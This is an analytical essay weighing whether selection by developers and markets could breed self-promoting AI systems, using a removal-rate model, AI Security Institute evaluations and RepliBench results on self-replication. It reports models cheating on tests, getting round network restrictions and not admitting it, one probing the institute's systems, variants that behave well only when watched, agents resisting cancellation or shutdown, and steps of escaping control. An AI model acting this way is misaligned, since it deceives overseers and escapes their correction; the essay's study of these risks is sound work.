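He is right that a choice made under pressure may not reflect what people want, but someone is still choosing. The label matters less than either side suggests. It matters more how closely the traits that get a system copied match the traits people would want it to have if they understood the consequences. The match is good for guide dogs but worse for pugs, because buyers who liked flat faces also got dogs that have trouble breathing.

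Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" to mean only that people control reproduction, and they don't claim that this makes anything safe, since some people want dangerous animals. Breeders have produced dogs that sometimes kill their owners, and an army could breed AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry adds that domestication is often shallow. Sheep are much tamer than their wild ancestors, but they still kick and struggle when people try to slaughter them. He thinks AI systems should have no trace of this instinct. It helps that their designers don't start from a wild animal, but language models are trained on the writing of people who were afraid to die.

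### How much removal is enough?

A small model makes the disagreement more precise. Take a large population of AI agents, 1 per cent of which have a self-promoting trait, such as talking their users out of cancelling them. Let w be the relative fitness of these agents, meaning the number of copies they leave for every copy an ordinary agent leaves, and suppose it is 1.1. In each generation, developers find and remove a share r of the self-promoting copies. The ratio of self-promoting agents to ordinary ones then changes each generation by a factor of

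w × (1 − r)

With no removal, the ratio of self-promoting agents to other agents starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each generation. It is about 97 to 99 after 48 generations and about 107 to 99 after 49, so self-promoting agents are then the majority.

If developers remove 20 per cent of the self-promoting copies, the factor is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the trait dwindles. If they remove only 5 per cent, it is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the trait still spreads, though more slowly. The trait neither grows nor shrinks when the factor is exactly 1, which requires

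r = 1 − 1/w = 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.091

| Share removed each generation | Effective fitness | What happens to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | Passes half the population after 49 generations |
| 5% | 1.045 | Passes half after 105 generations |
| About 9% | 1.00 | Stays at 1% |
| 20% | 0.88 | Falls to about 0.002% after 49 generations |

This gives some support to Boudry and Friederich's view. If a self-promoting trait has only a small advantage, developers don't have to catch most of the agents that have it. A mediocre check is enough, as long as they use it every generation. A larger advantage requires a better check. If the trait doubled the rate of copying, for example, developers would have to remove half of the copies that had it.

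The check also has to distinguish between the two kinds of agent. If it removes 20 per cent of both kinds, the ratio between them still grows by a tenth each generation, and the check only makes the population smaller. A company that often retires old agents without looking at how they behave has the same problem.

How worrying 49 generations is depends on what counts as a generation. If each generation is a new model release and there are two releases a year, the trait would take about 25 years to take over, giving people plenty of time to notice. If agents pass instructions to new agents every day, it would take seven weeks. The calculation also suits large populations better than small ones. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so there may be too few models for a trait to start in 1 per cent of them, and a few people decide what happens to each one. Far more businesses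 adapt these models for their own purposes, so the calculation fits their agents better.

### Systems that only appear docile

The model treats the removal rate as fixed, but developers can remove only the agents they detect, so removal itself may favour traits that are hard to detect. Suppose a second self-promoting variant behaves well whenever it is likely to be observed. It misses some opportunities as a result, so its relative fitness is 1.08 instead of 1.1, but developers catch only 5 per cent of its copies. Its effective fitness is 1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026. If developers remove 20 per cent of the openly self-promoting agents, that variant will die out while the second slowly spreads. The second variant would grow from 1 per cent of the population to more than half in about 180 generations.

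Boudry and Friederich discuss a version of this objection in which a selfish system understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness in order to be chosen. They agree that a system might do this, but they say the argument is close to circular, because a system would need to be selfish already to have a reason to hide anything. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations, each a little more selfish than the last, without designers ever noticing and responding effectively. They know of no good reason to expect that.

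The charge of circularity works against the claim that selection would create selfishness through deliberate deception, but not against concealment in general. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and many of those birds throw out eggs that look wrong. Cuckoo eggs that resemble the host's are more likely to hatch, so the resemblance improves over generations without any intent to deceive. The variant in the example spreads for the same reason. A system could also have a motive to deceive without being selfish in the way evolved animals are. The coffee robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, yet it would benefit from hiding its plan to disable the switch.

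Their second answer is stronger, because the well-behaved variant in the example takes 180 generations and developers can improve their tests during that time. If they begin to catch 8 per cent of the variant's copies instead of 5, its effective fitness falls to 1.08 × 0.92 = 0.99, and it starts to decline. So the outcome depends on whether detection improves faster than concealment.

Recent evidence on detection is mixed. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or getting round restrictions on their network access. When asked afterwards, they admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal it either. In one case, a setup mistake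 made the task impossible, and a model used an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. It also found that more capable models didn't cheat more, and concluded that the behaviour depended mainly on how developers had trained them. This supports Boudry and Friederich, because it suggests that developers can change the behaviour. But all five models cheated, so a customer who wanted one that never did couldn't have found it among them. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored were weakening. If this continues, the removal rate will tend to fall unless developers find better methods.

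### Traits that sell but nobody chose

Even if developers select with foresight, the market may produce something that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that fierce competition between companies doesn't always make products more dangerous. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete, because passengers care about safety and avoid airlines that seem careless. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear energy is now one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even including accidents, though critics once expected competition to erode its safety standards.

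These examples show that Hendrycks can't infer danger from competition alone, and he mentions aviation's record himself. But as Boudry and Friederich say, safety improved because customers wanted it, regulators enforced it and companies were liable for accidents. We can therefore learn little from the examples about a market without those conditions.

They consider two ways in which AI might be different. First, it has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail. They reply that wide use also means many kinds of test, each of which selects against some bad behaviour. Second, developers don't understand how their systems work inside. They reply that breeders knew nothing about DNA for thousands of years and still produced tame animals, although their ignorance sometimes led to accidents, such as poisonous potatoes.

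Another difference, which seems more important, is whether buyers notice a fault and suffer from it themselves. Anyone who eats a poisonous potato soon knows that something is wrong, and a plane crash is on the news within the hour. A customer whose assistant flatters him may never notice the harm, and may recommend it to his friends. If an agent wins contracts for its owner by misleading other firms, the harm falls on those firms. Market competition works against faults that buyers can see and suffer from, but it does much less against faults that are invisible or harm other people, and it can reward such faults.

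Markets probably reward AI systems most directly for being hard to give up. Some software companies already make their products harder to give up by hiding the button for cancelling a subscription. If a company trained its agents to maximise renewals, they might learn to make customers dependent on them, even if no one at the company had asked for that. This would be a self-promoting trait in Hendrycks's sense, but it is much narrower than a general desire for dominance, and the company could stop it by training the agents for something else.

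Governments that compete over AI want powerful systems more than pleasant ones. Boudry says that even they don't want a system that might turn on them, since the maker of a killer robot doesn't want to be its target. He is surely right about that, but Hendrycks argues that governments in a race may use a system before finding out whether it might turn on them.

Traits can also pass from one model to the next without anyone choosing them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one language model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, though the lists contained no reference to owls. This happened only when the two models started from the same or a very similar base model. Developers often train new models partly on text from older ones, so some inheritance of this kind may already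 occur. It isn't selection on its own, and it would support Hendrycks's argument only if an inherited trait also affected which models people copied.

### Losing control of copying

An animal goes *feral* when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates. Boudry and Friederich regard house cats as only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. An AI system would go feral if it copied itself without human supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computers and money, Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks would be right that they would probably evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off, and that they would be a grave danger to people. The Kempner Institute's grid worlds give this a little support, since some of the simple agents that reproduced there evolved to attack each other without anyone rewarding them for it.

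Developers already can't recall a model once they have published its parameters. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people can cheaply remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer can't repair faults in copies on other people's computers. In the selection model, the developer's removal rate for those copies is therefore zero. But these models are still under human control in one respect, because other people decide whether to copy them.

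The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests whether models have the abilities needed to copy themselves without help. A model would have to obtain its own parameters, get money or computing power, set itself up on new machines, and keep running there without people regaining control. The tasks include opening an account with a cloud provider, stealing parameters from a protected server, and setting up a copy that can set up another copy. The institute runs the tasks in a closed environment, with simulated versions of many outside services.

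In the first round of tests, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but none fooled an identity check that required a selfie and a matching identity card. *RepliBench* concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

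The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. They were still much better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

A score of 60 per cent sounds closer to self-replication than it is. Suppose a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of the four stages, and that success at one stage didn't affect the next. It would complete all four in

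0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

or 13 per cent of attempts. To keep spreading, each copy would have to leave more than one successor on average before someone shut it down. At 13 per cent, that takes at least eight attempts, any of which might attract attention. Real services are also harder to deceive than simulated ones. On the other hand, a program can make eight attempts very quickly, and the chance of completing all four stages rises steeply as models improve. At 90 per cent a stage it would be 66 per cent, and two attempts would be enough.

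The tests also don't show what a model would do if nobody asked it to replicate. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model could replicate in practice, or that it would try spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the results as a record of what systems can do in controlled tests, not a prediction. The results also stop in 2025, and developers had released considerably more capable models by late 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a model can get out of a test environment, but an agent can act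 on another company's computers without copying its own parameters onto them.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that even fully independent AI systems would evolve blindly. A superintelligent system that could redesign itself would have no reason to leave its future to trial and error, and it would probably plan its successors more carefully than any breeder. This seems right for a single system with no rivals. If there were many rivals, however, each could plan only its own successors, and competition would still decide which ones lasted, as it does among carefully planned businesses.

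A model that made only exact copies of itself could spread widely, as a computer virus does, but its descendants wouldn't get any better at spreading. Evolution would begin if the copies changed, for example by rewriting their own instructions or training on what they had learned. The copies that people found hardest to remove would then become more common, whatever goal the original had.
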